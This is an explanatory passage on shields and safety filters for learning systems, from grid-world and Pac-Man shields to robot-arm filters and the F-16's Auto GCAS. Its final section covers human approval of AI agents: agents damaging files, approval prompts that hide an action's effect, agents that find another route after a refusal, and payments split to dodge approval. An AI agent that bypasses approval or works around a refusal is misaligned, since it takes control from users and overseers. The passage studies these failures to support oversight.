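Adding a deadline to a requirement lets a monitor detect violations, but halting the system can't enforce the deadline, as Schneider's ten-second example shows. A robot at risk of missing its recharge deadline has to set off for the charger in time. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026) developed a safety filter that makes a robot do this throughout training, even when the charger moves unpredictably.

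The filter continuously calculates how much time the robot can spare. For a single target, this is

spare time = τ − (d + vτ) / (u − w),

where τ is the time left before the deadline, d is the distance to the target, v is the target's top speed, u is the robot's top speed and w is the strongest disturbance, such as wind, that could slow it down. The formula assumes that the target flees at full speed until the deadline. Suppose a charger is 30 metres away and can move at 0.5 m/s, and the robot can manage 2 m/s against a disturbance of up to 0.5 m/s. With 60 seconds left, the worst-case distance is 60 metres, which takes 40 seconds to cover at 1.5 m/s, so the robot has 20 seconds to spare.

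While spare time is plentiful, the policy can maximize its own reward. As the spare time runs down, the filter changes the policy's command only as much as needed to keep the spare time from falling below zero. When there are several targets, a planning step first finds an order in which the robot can reach them all on time, and the filter then acts on the most urgent deadline.

Yüksel and colleagues tested this in simulation on a robot that earned reward by reaching and monitoring a goal region. In one task, it also had to visit one of two moving chargers at least once every 90 steps, and it satisfied the rule at a rate of 99.56% during training. A harder task added timed visits to two randomly moving targets, with a stay of 10 steps at each, and the rate fell to 95.2%. In both tasks the robot earned less reward than one trained without the rules, because it had to keep leaving the goal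 region.

In most of the failures, the robot arrived late. When its speed limit prevents a sufficient correction, the filter relaxes its condition as little as possible. Yüksel and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting delay, but the bound depends on how much the filter had to relax, so it doesn't give a fixed maximum in advance. Their robot can change speed and direction instantly, which removes the braking problem. They suggest allowing for the time a real robot needs to turn, but leave a full analysis of more complex motion to later work.

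### Rules that no single run can settle

Some rules concern how a system's runs relate to each other, so checking a single run can't show whether the system obeys them. Schneider's example is information flow, where whether a program's output reveals a secret depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different. Ligatti and colleagues mention a rule that a program's cryptographic keys must be evenly distributed over all its runs, which can't be checked from one run because any single key is compatible with it.

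Equal treatment is another such rule. Suppose a software agent screens loan applications and rejects one from a woman. The rejection may be reasonable on its own, but it is unequal treatment if, in a different run, the agent would have accepted the same application from a man.

Designers can sometimes enforce a stricter rule that applies to single runs, as Schneider notes for information flow. A ban on sending messages after reading a file prevents the program from leaking the file's contents in a message, but it also blocks harmless messages. For the loans, a fixed credit-score threshold would guarantee the same decision for any two applicants with the same score, but it would ignore everything else about them.

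A human approver who sees one application at a time has the same problem as the monitor, because the missing information is in the other applications. Approvers who remember earlier applications may notice a pattern, but a program can also look for one in a log, which remains available when approvers change shifts. A more direct test is to submit the same application twice, changing only the applicant's sex. Software can run that test on many applications, but people still have to decide which differences between applicants justify different decisions.

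## Guarantees when outcomes are random or partly hidden

The water tank's shield can rule out an overflow because its model puts hard limits on the flows. Many systems have no such limits. Another aircraft may fly so erratically that a shield can't guarantee a drone will avoid it, and any sensor or motor can fail. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, it is too optimistic to assume that sensors never fail, but a worst-case model in which they always fail is too pessimistic to be useful. No absolute shield exists if every action is unsafe in the worst case.

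Engineers can then accept a small risk. Like the shields of Pranger and Könighofer, a probabilistic shield allows an action if its risk is at most a threshold ε, assuming the safest possible choices afterwards. Here the risk covers only the next h steps, where h is called the horizon.

Without a horizon, the definition often classes every action as unsafe. Suppose a drone has a 0.1% chance of a fatal fault at every step, whatever it does. The probability of a crash is 63% over 1,000 steps and approaches 100% as the flight goes on, so every action would fail any threshold below 100%. An engineer might set h to the length of the mission, the battery life or the time an emergency procedure takes. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, also argue for a short horizon because errors in the model accumulate over longer ones.

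### Computing the lowest achievable risk

Let xₕ(s) be the lowest achievable probability of reaching a bad state within h steps from state s. It is 1 if s is already bad, and 0 if s is not bad and no steps remain. In all other cases,

xₕ(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · xₕ₋₁(s′),

where the sum is the action's risk, as in Tempestpy's formula, with xₕ₋₁(s′) in place of m(s′). A program starts with h = 0 and works upwards, in time proportional to the number of states, actions and steps.

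Suppose a drone in a narrow street can be in one of three states: street, open square or crashed. If it continues along the street, it crashes with probability 4% and otherwise remains in the street. If it tries to leave, it crashes with probability 2%, reaches the square with probability 48%, and stays in the street with probability 50% because of the wind. In the square it can hover without risk, so the square's value is always 0.

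| Horizon | Risk of leaving | Risk of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 2% | 4% |
| 2 steps | 2% + 50% × 2% = 3% | 4% + 96% × 2% = 5.9% |
| 3 steps | 2% + 50% × 3% = 3.5% | 4% + 96% × 3% = 6.9% |

Leaving the street is always the safer choice, so the risk of leaving is also the street's value in the next row. With a threshold of 5%, a shield that looks one step ahead would let the drone continue, but one that looks two steps ahead would not, because a drone that survives the first step still has to get out of the street.

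### Risk per action or risk per run

This definition judges each action by the risk from that moment on and ignores risks the policy has already taken. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains the alternatives with a thought experiment. Suppose action A is harmless, action B leads to a bad state with probability 0.1, and the probability of reaching a bad state within four steps may not exceed 0.1. A policy can meet this limit by using B at most once. When a policy asks for B, a shield could:

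- allow it, because the policy can still choose A from then on;
- allow it only if the policy has not used B before;
- never allow it.

The survey adopts the first rule. The second amounts to a budget for the whole run, and the survey objects that it blocks actions because of past risks that did no harm, and that such shields tend to be conservative and hard to compute. A complete ban on B works in this example, but in other models a ban this strict can leave a policy with no permitted action even though safe policies exist.

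Under the adopted rule, however, a policy can choose B every time. Four uses lead to a bad state with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34, even though each decision stays within the threshold of 0.1. The survey acknowledges this. An operator who sent out 1,000 such drones would lose about 344 instead of 100. Likewise, a human approver who accepts a 1% risk 100 times has accepted a 63% chance of at least one accident.

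Engineers can still bound the total risk by adding up the individual risks. *RECREG* (2026), which describes a shield that can hand control to a safe backup policy, proves that the probability of having reached a bad state by a given step is less than the sum of the thresholds applied before it. Four thresholds of 0.1 give a bound of 0.4, slightly above the true 0.34. To keep the total within 0.1, an engineer could lower each threshold to 0.025, but the shield would then never allow B.

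### What a budget for the whole run costs

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built a shield that does limit the total. They attach a number to each state, the risk that the policy may still take. Along with each action, the policy has to propose a budget for every state that might come next. The proposal must meet two conditions:

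- The average of the new budgets, weighted by the probability of each next state, is no higher than the current budget.
- No new budget is lower than the lowest achievable risk in that state.

A crashed drone has a risk of 1, so the crashed state needs a budget of 1. If the policy has a budget of 0.1 and uses B, the budget q that remains if the drone survives has to satisfy 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × q ≤ 0.1. This means q must be 0, so the policy can use only A from then on. If B carried a risk of 0.04 instead, the budget would fall to 0.0625 after one use and 0.023 after two, which is too little for a third. The total risk of two uses is 7.8%, and a third would raise it to 11.5%.

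Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy following these rules stays within the total limit, both during and after training. They also prove that the best such policy earns almost as much reward as the best safe policy of any kind. However, the engineer must know the probabilities of all safety-relevant events, and the policy must learn how to allocate its budget as well as how to act. A policy trained without budgets can't simply be connected to this shield. *ProSh* (2025) attaches similar budgets without a known model, but the budgets limit an expected cost and the guarantees are approximate.

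*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield that looks only at the policy's actions can both limit the total risk and never interfere with a safe policy. A drone example illustrates the paper's counterexample. The wind carries the drone into a left or a right street with equal probability, and each street offers a safe action and an unsafe one that certainly causes a crash. The total risk may not exceed 0.5. A policy that chooses the unsafe action in only one street, whether left or right, meets this limit, but a policy that chooses it in both always crashes.

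Suppose the drone is in the left street and the policy chooses the reckless action. Whether the policy is safe depends on what it would have done in the right street, which the shield never observes. If the shield blocks reckless actions on the left, it interferes with a safe policy. If it allows them there, it has to block them on the right, which interferes with a different safe policy. The budget shield avoids this problem because the policy sets a budget for each street before the wind blows. For example, it can assign 1 to the left street and 0 to the right, which averages 0.5.

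Heck and colleagues tried several compromises for shields that see only actions. A pessimistic shield treats the policy as if it acted as dangerously as possible everywhere else. This kept the total risk within the limit, but in their tests it permitted only the actions an absolute shield would permit. An optimistic shield treats the policy as if it acted as safely as possible elsewhere, and it blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions. Their most practical design starts strict and learns from a log of past runs which further actions it can allow without exceeding the limit. It was much more permissive than the pessimistic shield and equally safe, but it can need a very large log.

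### Experiments with Pac-Man and forklifts

Jansen and colleagues tested shields of the kind that judges each action from the present moment on. Instead of a fixed threshold, they compared each action with the safest one available. Their shield allows an action if

δ × (risk of the action) ≤ (lowest risk of any action in that state),

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. At δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. At δ = 1, only the safest actions remain, and at δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. They chose a relative rule because in some states every action is dangerous, and a fixed threshold would then block them all.

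Under the relative rule, if one action carries no risk, the shield blocks every action with even a slight risk. If the safest action has a 30% risk, a shield with δ = 0.5 accepts actions with up to a 60% risk. δ therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed level of risk that a person could judge acceptable. Heck and colleagues note that it is hard to tune and gives no guarantee about the total risk.

In the video game Pac-Man, the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts try to catch it. Jansen and colleagues first estimated how ghosts move by observing them in small mazes. They left the dots out of the safety model because dots affect the score but not the danger. This reduced the model of the classic maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². That was still too many to analyse at once, so they looked only ten steps ahead, treated each ghost separately and split the work into many models of about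 a million states each. If the learner's score stopped improving, the shield temporarily became less strict.

The results cover 300 training games per maze. A game ends when the player has collected every dot or a ghost catches it.

| Maze size and ghosts | Time to compute the shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield | Average score without and with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
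| 9 × 7, one ghost | 10 minutes | 4% | 84% | −360 and 535 |
| 17 × 6, two ghosts | 18 minutes | 4% | 40% | −196 and 254 |
| 17 × 10, three ghosts | 61 minutes | 1% | 7% | −221 and −41 |
| 27 × 25, four ghosts | 5.5 hours | 0% | 0% | −129 and 340 |

The shield improved the score in every maze, but a ghost still caught the shielded player in 16% of games in the easiest maze and in practically all games in the hardest. Jansen and colleagues explain that three or four ghosts can encircle the player, and that looking ten steps ahead is not enough to prevent this. By the time the danger is within ten steps, even the safest action may be a bad one.

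In the other experiment, a forklift collected packages in a simulated warehouse that it shared with other forklifts. The shield covered only the crossings nearest the exit, where traffic was densest. The share of successful runs rose from 16% with no shield to 31% with two shielded crossings, 59% with four and 71% with eight. Shielding more than eight made little difference, so an engineer may avoid much of the computation by shielding only the few places where accidents happen.

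### Computing risks during operation

Most of the states covered by those hours of computation never occur in an actual game. An online shield calculates risks only for the situations the system is about to face. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) relies on the fact that many systems have no decisions to make most of the time. A robot in a corridor has no choice to make until it reaches the next junction, so the shield can use that time to calculate the risk of each exit.

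They tested this on a two-player version of the game Snake, in which each snake tries to be the first to eat five apples and loses if it collides. While the learner's snake moved along a corridor, the program calculated the risk of each turn at the next junction, accounting for everywhere the other snake might be by then. If the other snake chose a turn in the meantime, the program could update the result. With a horizon of 15 steps, the shielded learner never lost through a collision and won about 96% of games, compared with 54% for an unshielded one.

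The time available limits how far ahead an online shield can look, because the computation grows exponentially with the horizon. In 200 measurements per setting, horizons of up to 17 steps always took less than a second. At 20 steps the worst case was about 3 seconds, and near 30 steps the average exceeded 10 seconds and the worst cases took minutes. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the longest horizons would still suit factory robots whose individual tasks last several minutes, but a car in traffic does not have that much time between decisions.

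### When the state is partly hidden

All these shields require the system's current state to be known. In fog, a drone's sensors may show only that it is over one of several cells. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) keeps a list of every state the system might be in. After each action, it replaces the states on the list with all the states the action could have led to, then removes those that don't fit the latest observation.

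Suppose the drone could be over cell 4 or cell 5, and there is a building north of cell 5. The shield blocks "north", even though the move would be harmless from cell 4. If the drone flies west instead, it arrives over cell 3 or cell 4. If it then detects a wall visible only from cell 3, the list shrinks to one entry and more actions become available. In general, the shield permits an action only if the policy can stay safe afterwards, whichever state on the resulting list is the true one.

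This gives an absolute guarantee without requiring probabilities, because whether a crash is possible depends only on which transitions can happen, not on how often they do. For rules that only forbid bad states, a conservative model like the water tank's is enough.

Carr and colleagues tested the shield in six simulated grid worlds. Over 5,000 training episodes, a learner without a shield broke the safety rule in 3,153 on average, and a shielded learner in none. They also gave some learners the list of possible states without blocking any actions. The list sped up learning, but these learners still made unsafe choices because it describes where the system may be now, not what an action will lead to.

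The method is conservative because it keeps a state on the list however unlikely that state is. In one grid world, where the learner had to escape a faster robot, the shield blocked moves that were very unlikely to cause a collision and hardly improved the reward. The learner could sometimes shorten the list by scanning the whole grid instead of moving. The method can also require a lot of computation, because n states can form up to 2ⁿ different lists. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) limits this growth with smaller sub-shields, which cap the length of the lists.

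### Probabilities known only within bounds

Probabilistic shields have so far relied on exact probabilities, which engineers rarely know. Engineers can estimate these probabilities from data, but an estimate may be too low. If an action has caused no crash in 100 trials, the simplest estimate of its risk is zero, and a shield built on that estimate would treat the action as harmless.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each estimated probability with an interval that very probably contains the true value. It then computes a budget shield for the least favourable probabilities within those intervals at every step.

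All the intervals have to be correct at once, which makes each one wide. Suppose a model has 1,000 transitions and the engineer wants 95% confidence in the whole set. With the statistical method Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use, the crash probability could still be as high as 10% after 100 trials without a crash. After 20,000 such trials, the upper limit falls to 0.05%. It never reaches zero, so data alone can't prove that a transition is impossible. They therefore assume either that the engineer knows which transitions can occur, or that every transition that can occur has at least some known minimum probability.

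Under these assumptions, they prove with the chosen confidence that every policy the shield permits keeps the total risk within the limit in the real environment. The guarantee involves two separate probabilities. A limit of 5% means that up to one run in twenty may break the rule, and a confidence of 95% means there is up to a 5% chance that the data were misleading and the limit doesn't hold. They also prove that the reward lost through caution shrinks as the intervals narrow, provided that some policy would stay below the limit by some margin.

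The experiments used six small simulated environments, including two versions of Pac-Man, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action. With few samples, the robust shields were much safer than required and the learners earned less reward. In the version of Pac-Man where the player sometimes slips, the intervals were at first so wide that no shield could meet the limit. With more samples, the rewards approached those earned with a shield that had the exact probabilities. Shields built on simple estimates often earned high rewards but frequently broke the safety limit when the number of samples was small or moderate.

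These tests are a weak check on the guarantee because each evaluation used only 15 episodes for each of three random seeds. Those 45 episodes are too few to reliably distinguish a 5% failure rate from an 8% one. The case for the robust shield therefore rests mainly on the proof, which applies to the system that produced the samples. In the experiments, that system was a simulator, which can repeat a dangerous action 20,000 times at no risk. Engineers can't safely do that with a real drone, so they would have to rely on records of earlier flights or on a simulator that matches the real aircraft.

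## Safety filters on robots and aircraft

The shields described so far use models with a finite number of states and actions, but a real robot's position, speed and motor commands vary continuously. Engineers call a shield for such systems a safety filter or, in aerospace, run time assurance. It sends the policy's command on unchanged, alters it, or hands control to a backup controller.

A safety filter keeps the system within a set of states from which the controller can avoid ever breaking a rule. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) calls this a safe set. The largest possible safe set corresponds to the winning region in the water tank game.

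### Stopping before a line

Suppose a robot is driving straight towards a line that it must not cross. Let d be its distance from the line, v its speed and b its strongest braking. Its braking distance is again v²/(2b), so the distance it would have left after braking fully is

h = d − v²/(2b).

At 2 m/s with braking of 2 m/s², the robot needs 1 metre to stop. If it is 1.5 metres from the line, h is 0.5 metres.

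In temporal logic, the rule is G(d ≥ 0). A filter enforces the stricter rule G(h ≥ 0), which the robot can always obey by braking. Formal rules for automated cars, covered in a later section, start from similar stopping distances. This robot can illustrate all three main techniques used in safety filters.

### Switching to a backup

In the Simplex scheme, the learned policy stays in control as long as a trusted backup controller could still recover from whatever the policy does next. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, give the switching rule, which in words is:

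- if the policy's command would lead to a state in the safe set, carry it out;
- otherwise, carry out the backup's command.

The robot's backup is full braking. Suppose the robot is moving at 2 m/s and receives a new command every 0.1 seconds, and the policy's current command is to accelerate at 1 m/s². By the next command, the robot would be moving at 2.1 m/s, would have covered 0.205 metres, and would need another 1.10 metres to stop. The filter therefore allows the command if the robot is at least 1.31 metres from the line and brakes fully if it is closer.

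Engineers can work out the safe set in advance, as with the formula for h, or leave it implicit. If it is implicit, the filter simulates the backup from the predicted state at every step and checks whether the run breaks a rule. Hamilton and colleagues note that simulation takes more computing time but is often easier to set up, because it is hard to find a formula for the safe set that isn't overly cautious. A simulation covers only a limited period, so it should end in a state where the system can safely stay, such as a standstill.

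The backup can be far simpler than the policy. According to Hobbs and colleagues, verifying a filter gets no harder as the policy becomes more complex, and engineers don't have to repeat the work when they change the policy. But they say engineers still need some confidence in the policy itself. Hamilton and colleagues add that a policy trained with a filter may come to depend on it, a problem that a later section discusses.

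### Reachable sets

A reachable set contains every state a system could get into within a given time, according to its model. It is useful when something other than the robot is moving. If a person who can walk at up to 1.5 m/s replaces the line in the example, they could cover 1.5 metres in the one second the robot takes to stop, so the robot has to start braking at 2.5 metres instead of 1 metre.

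Engineers can also compute reachable sets backwards, as in the water-tank game, to find every state from which a collision is unavoidable. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method for continuous motion, gives each state x the value

V(x) = the largest minimum margin that the controller can guarantee from x onwards,

where the margin might be the distance to the nearest obstacle. This is the best robustness score for an "always" rule that the system can still guarantee against the worst disturbances in the model. States with a value of zero or more form the safe set. As *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025) explains, the analysis also yields a backup controller, which steers towards higher values. For the robot and the line, V equals h, because full braking leaves the largest gap.

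Computing V exactly is practical only for systems with few variables, because the number of states multiplies with each added variable, as it does for shields. For more complex machines, researchers often train a neural network to approximate V. The guarantee then holds only if someone proves a bound on the network's errors.

### Changing the command as little as possible

A control barrier function assigns a number to each state that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. The function h in the example qualifies. At each step, the filter solves an optimisation problem:

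minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where u is the command sent to the robot, u_policy is the policy's command and α is a positive constant. The constraint limits how fast h may shrink. The limit tightens as h approaches zero, and at zero h may not shrink at all.

For the robot, u is acceleration, and h changes at the rate −v − vu/b. Substituting this into the constraint gives

u ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

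The table shows the result at 2 m/s with α = 1 per second, for a policy that wants to accelerate at 1 m/s².

| Distance to the line | h | Highest permitted acceleration | Command sent to the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 4 m | +2 m/s² | +1 m/s² (unchanged) |
| 4 m | 3 m | +1 m/s² | +1 m/s² (unchanged) |
| 3 m | 2 m | 0 | 0 |
| 2 m | 1 m | −1 m/s² | −1 m/s² |
| 1 m | 0 | −2 m/s² | −2 m/s² |

This filter starts to correct the command at 4 metres and increases the braking gradually, whereas the Simplex filter does nothing until 1.31 metres and then brakes fully. With α = 10, the barrier filter would wait until 1.3 metres. The barrier filter always makes the smallest change to the command at that moment, which may not be the least disruptive change for the whole task.

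*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) compares the two filter styles on a real robot arm holding a bag that spills when lifted. Without a filter, a fixed sequence of commands always spilled the bag. The switching filter lifted the bag the least but also allowed the least movement along the table. Both filters relied on a learned estimate of safety, so the experiment tested their behaviour rather than a proof of safety.

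All three techniques enforce "always" rules. Engineers can enforce a deadline by replacing distance with another quantity. For example, Yüksel and colleagues' filter kept a robot's spare time from falling below zero.

### What the proofs leave open

Like the water tank's shield, a filter is only as reliable as its model. Suppose the floor is wet and the robot can brake at only 1 m/s² instead of 2. If it starts braking 1 metre from the line, it crosses at 1.4 m/s. If the brakes work but the sensor overstates the distance by 20 centimetres, the robot crosses at 0.9 m/s. Engineers can allow for both problems with a more conservative model, which makes the robot slow down earlier.

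A filter can also work well in tests that its proof does not cover. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) built a filter with a simple backup controller for several simulated systems, including an inverted pendulum and two quadrotor drones. They proved a condition under which using the backup never moves the system further from its target state, by a suitable measure, provided that the motors are not at their limits. The proof applies to a linearised model, which is accurate only near the target.

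Three of the systems met the condition, but the most complex, a drone with 12 state variables, did not. The study still included it to test how the method would perform without the proof. In simulation, the trained policy flew the drone without ever triggering the backup, so the result is evidence about the policy but doesn't show whether the backup would have worked.

### The F-16's ground-collision system

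The best-known safety filter in service, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), overrides a human pilot rather than a learned policy. It monitors an F-16 fighter while the pilot flies, and takes over if the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Hobbs and Li (2023) point out in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* that the system contains no machine learning.

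The system continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. According to Air Force Reserve Command, it acts as soon as the predicted path touches the terrain profile. It rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g (five times the force of gravity) until the aircraft is clear. The system is a Simplex filter with one simple backup manoeuvre.

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. When it was at 12,500 feet, the student's instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed an order to recover and then repeated it twice. The instructor had recognised the danger in time but could intervene only by radio, and the unconscious student could hear neither the orders nor the recorded warnings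 in the cockpit. Auto GCAS recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Hobbs and Li credit the system with saving 13 pilots in 12 aircraft since 2014. Lockheed Martin's head in Israel said in December 2026 that it had saved at least that many of each, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), a report on plans to fit the system to Israeli F-16s. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of crashes that the system failed to prevent. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop the system, says in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that the system can prevent 98% of fatal crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. Such crashes account for three quarters of F-16 pilot deaths.

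Much of the design work went into preventing unnecessary interventions. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the F-16 had six manual warning systems before Auto GCAS, and that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. The warnings could not help an unconscious pilot, and they often came so early that pilots ignored them or switched them off. One pilot in a study cited by Hobbs and Li expected pilots to turn off an automatic system after a single mistake.

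The developers therefore ranked their requirements as "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions", with the system's main purpose last. Auto GCAS acts only after a human pilot would have pulled up. The later it acts, the less room it has for errors in the terrain map or the predicted path. Engineers kept adjusting the balance between acting late and leaving room for error during testing, and Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* lists changes to the predictions, the recovery manoeuvre and the altitude buffers.

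Pilots also insisted on being able to override the system, and the first test team let them do so at any time. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, says that extensive testing and discussions with other test pilots changed that attitude. The system in service still has an override, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The override does not weaken the protection for an unconscious pilot, but it might for a disoriented pilot who is convinced that the aircraft is climbing.

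Auto GCAS has a narrow specification that doesn't cover collisions with other aircraft. AFRL attributes about 24% of F-16 losses to mid-air collisions, which a separate system is meant to prevent. Auto GCAS also depends on satellite positioning and its terrain database.

### Learned pilots with humans aboard

A learned policy has flown the X-62A, an F-16 modified for testing flight software, while safety pilots on board supervised and could switch the policy off. DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced in April 2024 that the aircraft had made 21 test flights for the agency's air-combat programme between December 2022 and September 2023. These included the first dogfights between an aircraft flown by a learned policy and an F-16 flown by a human. According to DARPA, the safety pilots did not have to switch the policy off during the dogfights.

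This is encouraging evidence about the policy but little evidence about the safety pilots, who had nothing to correct. The sample is also small, and even 21 flawless flights would be statistically compatible with a policy that needs a takeover on one flight in eight. Hobbs and colleagues note that commercial aviation requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. No test programme could demonstrate that rate through flights alone, which is a strong reason to want a filter that engineers can verify separately.

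### Robot arms near people

In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (2022), Thumm and Althoff used reachable sets to protect people from robot arms. Their filter calculates where a person could move and ensures that the arm can stop completely before the person is within its range. They tested it in simulation, using recordings of real human movements.

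A robot arm that must stop before any possible contact cannot collaborate closely with people. Thumm, Althoff and colleagues later developed SaRA-shield, a filter that allows contact with a moving arm but limits the arm's energy. A blow that pushes a hand away is less harmful than one that clamps it against a table, so the filter uses reachable sets to determine which kind of contact is possible and applies the corresponding limit. Halving the arm's speed cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter. In tests on a real arm, the filter slowed the arm enough to stay within the limits. The guarantee still depends on knowing where the person is, how fast people can move and how much energy each part of the body can absorb.

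### Filters on vision-language-action policies

A vision-language-action policy is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup in the bowl", into robot movements. It can complete its task but knock over a glass on the way. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a barrier filter called AEGIS to such a policy without retraining it. A second AI model names the object most likely to be in the way, a detector finds it in the image, and the software encloses it in an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere). The filter then keeps a second ellipsoid, around the robot's hand, from overlapping the first. It does this by solving an optimisation problem at each step, which takes about a third of a millisecond.

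Hu and colleagues prove that the robot's hand will not hit the obstacle if the system identifies the obstacle correctly, one ellipsoid fully encloses the hand, and another fully encloses the obstacle. With AEGIS, the robot still had collisions in 31% of simulated episodes. Hu and colleagues attribute these collisions mainly to errors made before the filter runs, such as naming the wrong object or underestimating its size. The filter also didn't cover the rest of the arm.

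*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) extends the method with five ellipsoids that cover the hand, wrist and forearm, and with software that tracks a moving hazard.

| Test | Collisions without and with filter | Tasks completed without and with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues: simulation, stationary obstacles | 83% and 31% | 58% and 68% |
| Agarwal: simulation, mostly moving hazards | 66% and 27% | 63% and 61% |
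| Agarwal: real arm, hazard carried by hand | 11 of 16 and 3 of 16 | 13 of 16 and 11 of 16 |

The simulations count a disturbance as small as 1 millimetre as a collision. When only episodes in which the arm touched the hazard are counted, the collision rate in Agarwal's simulations falls to 54% without the filter and 13% with it. The filter corrected about a quarter of the policy's commands. On the real arm, chance would not easily explain the drop in contacts, but 16 episodes per condition are too few to measure the benefit precisely or detect a modest effect on task completion.

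In Hu and colleagues' tests, the filter raised task completion because an unfiltered arm often knocked over an obstacle that then hid the target. But on the longest tasks, completion fell from 54% to 46%. The filter sometimes moved the arm into positions that were rare in the policy's training data, such as unusually high above the table, and the policy then behaved erratically. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* reports the same problem on a real arm, which was tested 20 times from each of three starting positions. From one of these positions, the filter occasionally pushed the policy into unfamiliar situations, and task success fell.

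Agarwal also measured how much protection is lost to imperfect perception. When the hazard moved 30 centimetres away during the task, the collision rate was 46% without a filter and 22% with it. With perfect knowledge of the hazard's shape and motion, the rate was still 18%, so better cameras alone would not have eliminated collisions. The filter doesn't cover the elbow and upper arm, and it only approximates how the covered parts move. If the optimisation problem has no solution, meaning that no acceptable correction exists, the software carries out the policy's original command without protection. A Simplex filter would have a backup for this case. Agarwal therefore treats the reduction in collisions as an experimental result, not a guarantee.

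### Robots that drive and walk

Filters for mobile robots increasingly rely on learned components too. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) describes such a filter for a wheeled robot that senses its surroundings only through a colour camera. Its developers trained it entirely in simulation and ran 180 episodes on a real robot, ten for each combination of policy, environment and filter setting. The filter raised the rates of success and collision-free driving for all the policies, although ten episodes give only a rough estimate for any one combination.

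Walking robots are harder to protect than wheeled ones, which can brake safely to a standstill, because a humanoid that stops mid-step may fall over. A humanoid also has too many variables for an exact reachability calculation. The filter in *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) therefore uses a neural network to estimate how safe each state is, and it adjusts the walking speed and direction sent to the robot's controller. The version that combined a camera with LiDAR, which measures distances with lasers, had the fewest collisions and the highest success rate. The researchers also ran the filter on a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, after further training on recordings from physical demonstrations.

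*FAITH* (2026) describes a filter that directly controls the same robot's 29 joints, so it has to handle balance and obstacles together. When its learned estimate of safety indicates that no safe action remains, the filter chooses actions intended to minimise the worst predicted harm. In one demonstration, the robot recovered from a light push without stepping on the boxes around it. The hardware tests produced no collision statistics and did not measure the effects of sensor noise or delays. The filter has no formal guarantee, because the learned estimate may be wrong.

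## How human approval works and how often it catches a bad action

The evidence on how well human approval works comes from experiments, not proofs. Most of the recent experiments involve software agents that ask their users for permission.

### From request to answer

Suppose a coding agent, which writes and runs programs for its user, is about to run the command "python3 setup.py", and the script would delete the user's files. The user can prevent the deletion only if five steps all succeed.

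| Step | What has to happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | The system pauses and asks before it acts | The user has switched off the prompts, or a rule lets the action through |
| Show | The prompt describes what the action will do | The prompt gives only a command or a file name |
| Understand | The person connects the action with what happened before | The evidence lies many steps back |
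| Judge | The person compares the effect with what they want | They assume that the agent is right |
| Answer | The person refuses in time, and the system obeys | The harm is already done, or the agent finds another route |

Many failures of human approval happen because the user sees no prompt, or sees one that doesn't make clear what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents damaging files, lists user review as a factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs,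 most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line.

A system that requires human approval only for certain actions can also miss a harmful combination of actions. In the simulations in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), an attacker who split a payment into small pieces always succeeded if the rules set no limit on the total, because no single piece triggered an approval prompt. The attack never succeeded when the rules limited the total.

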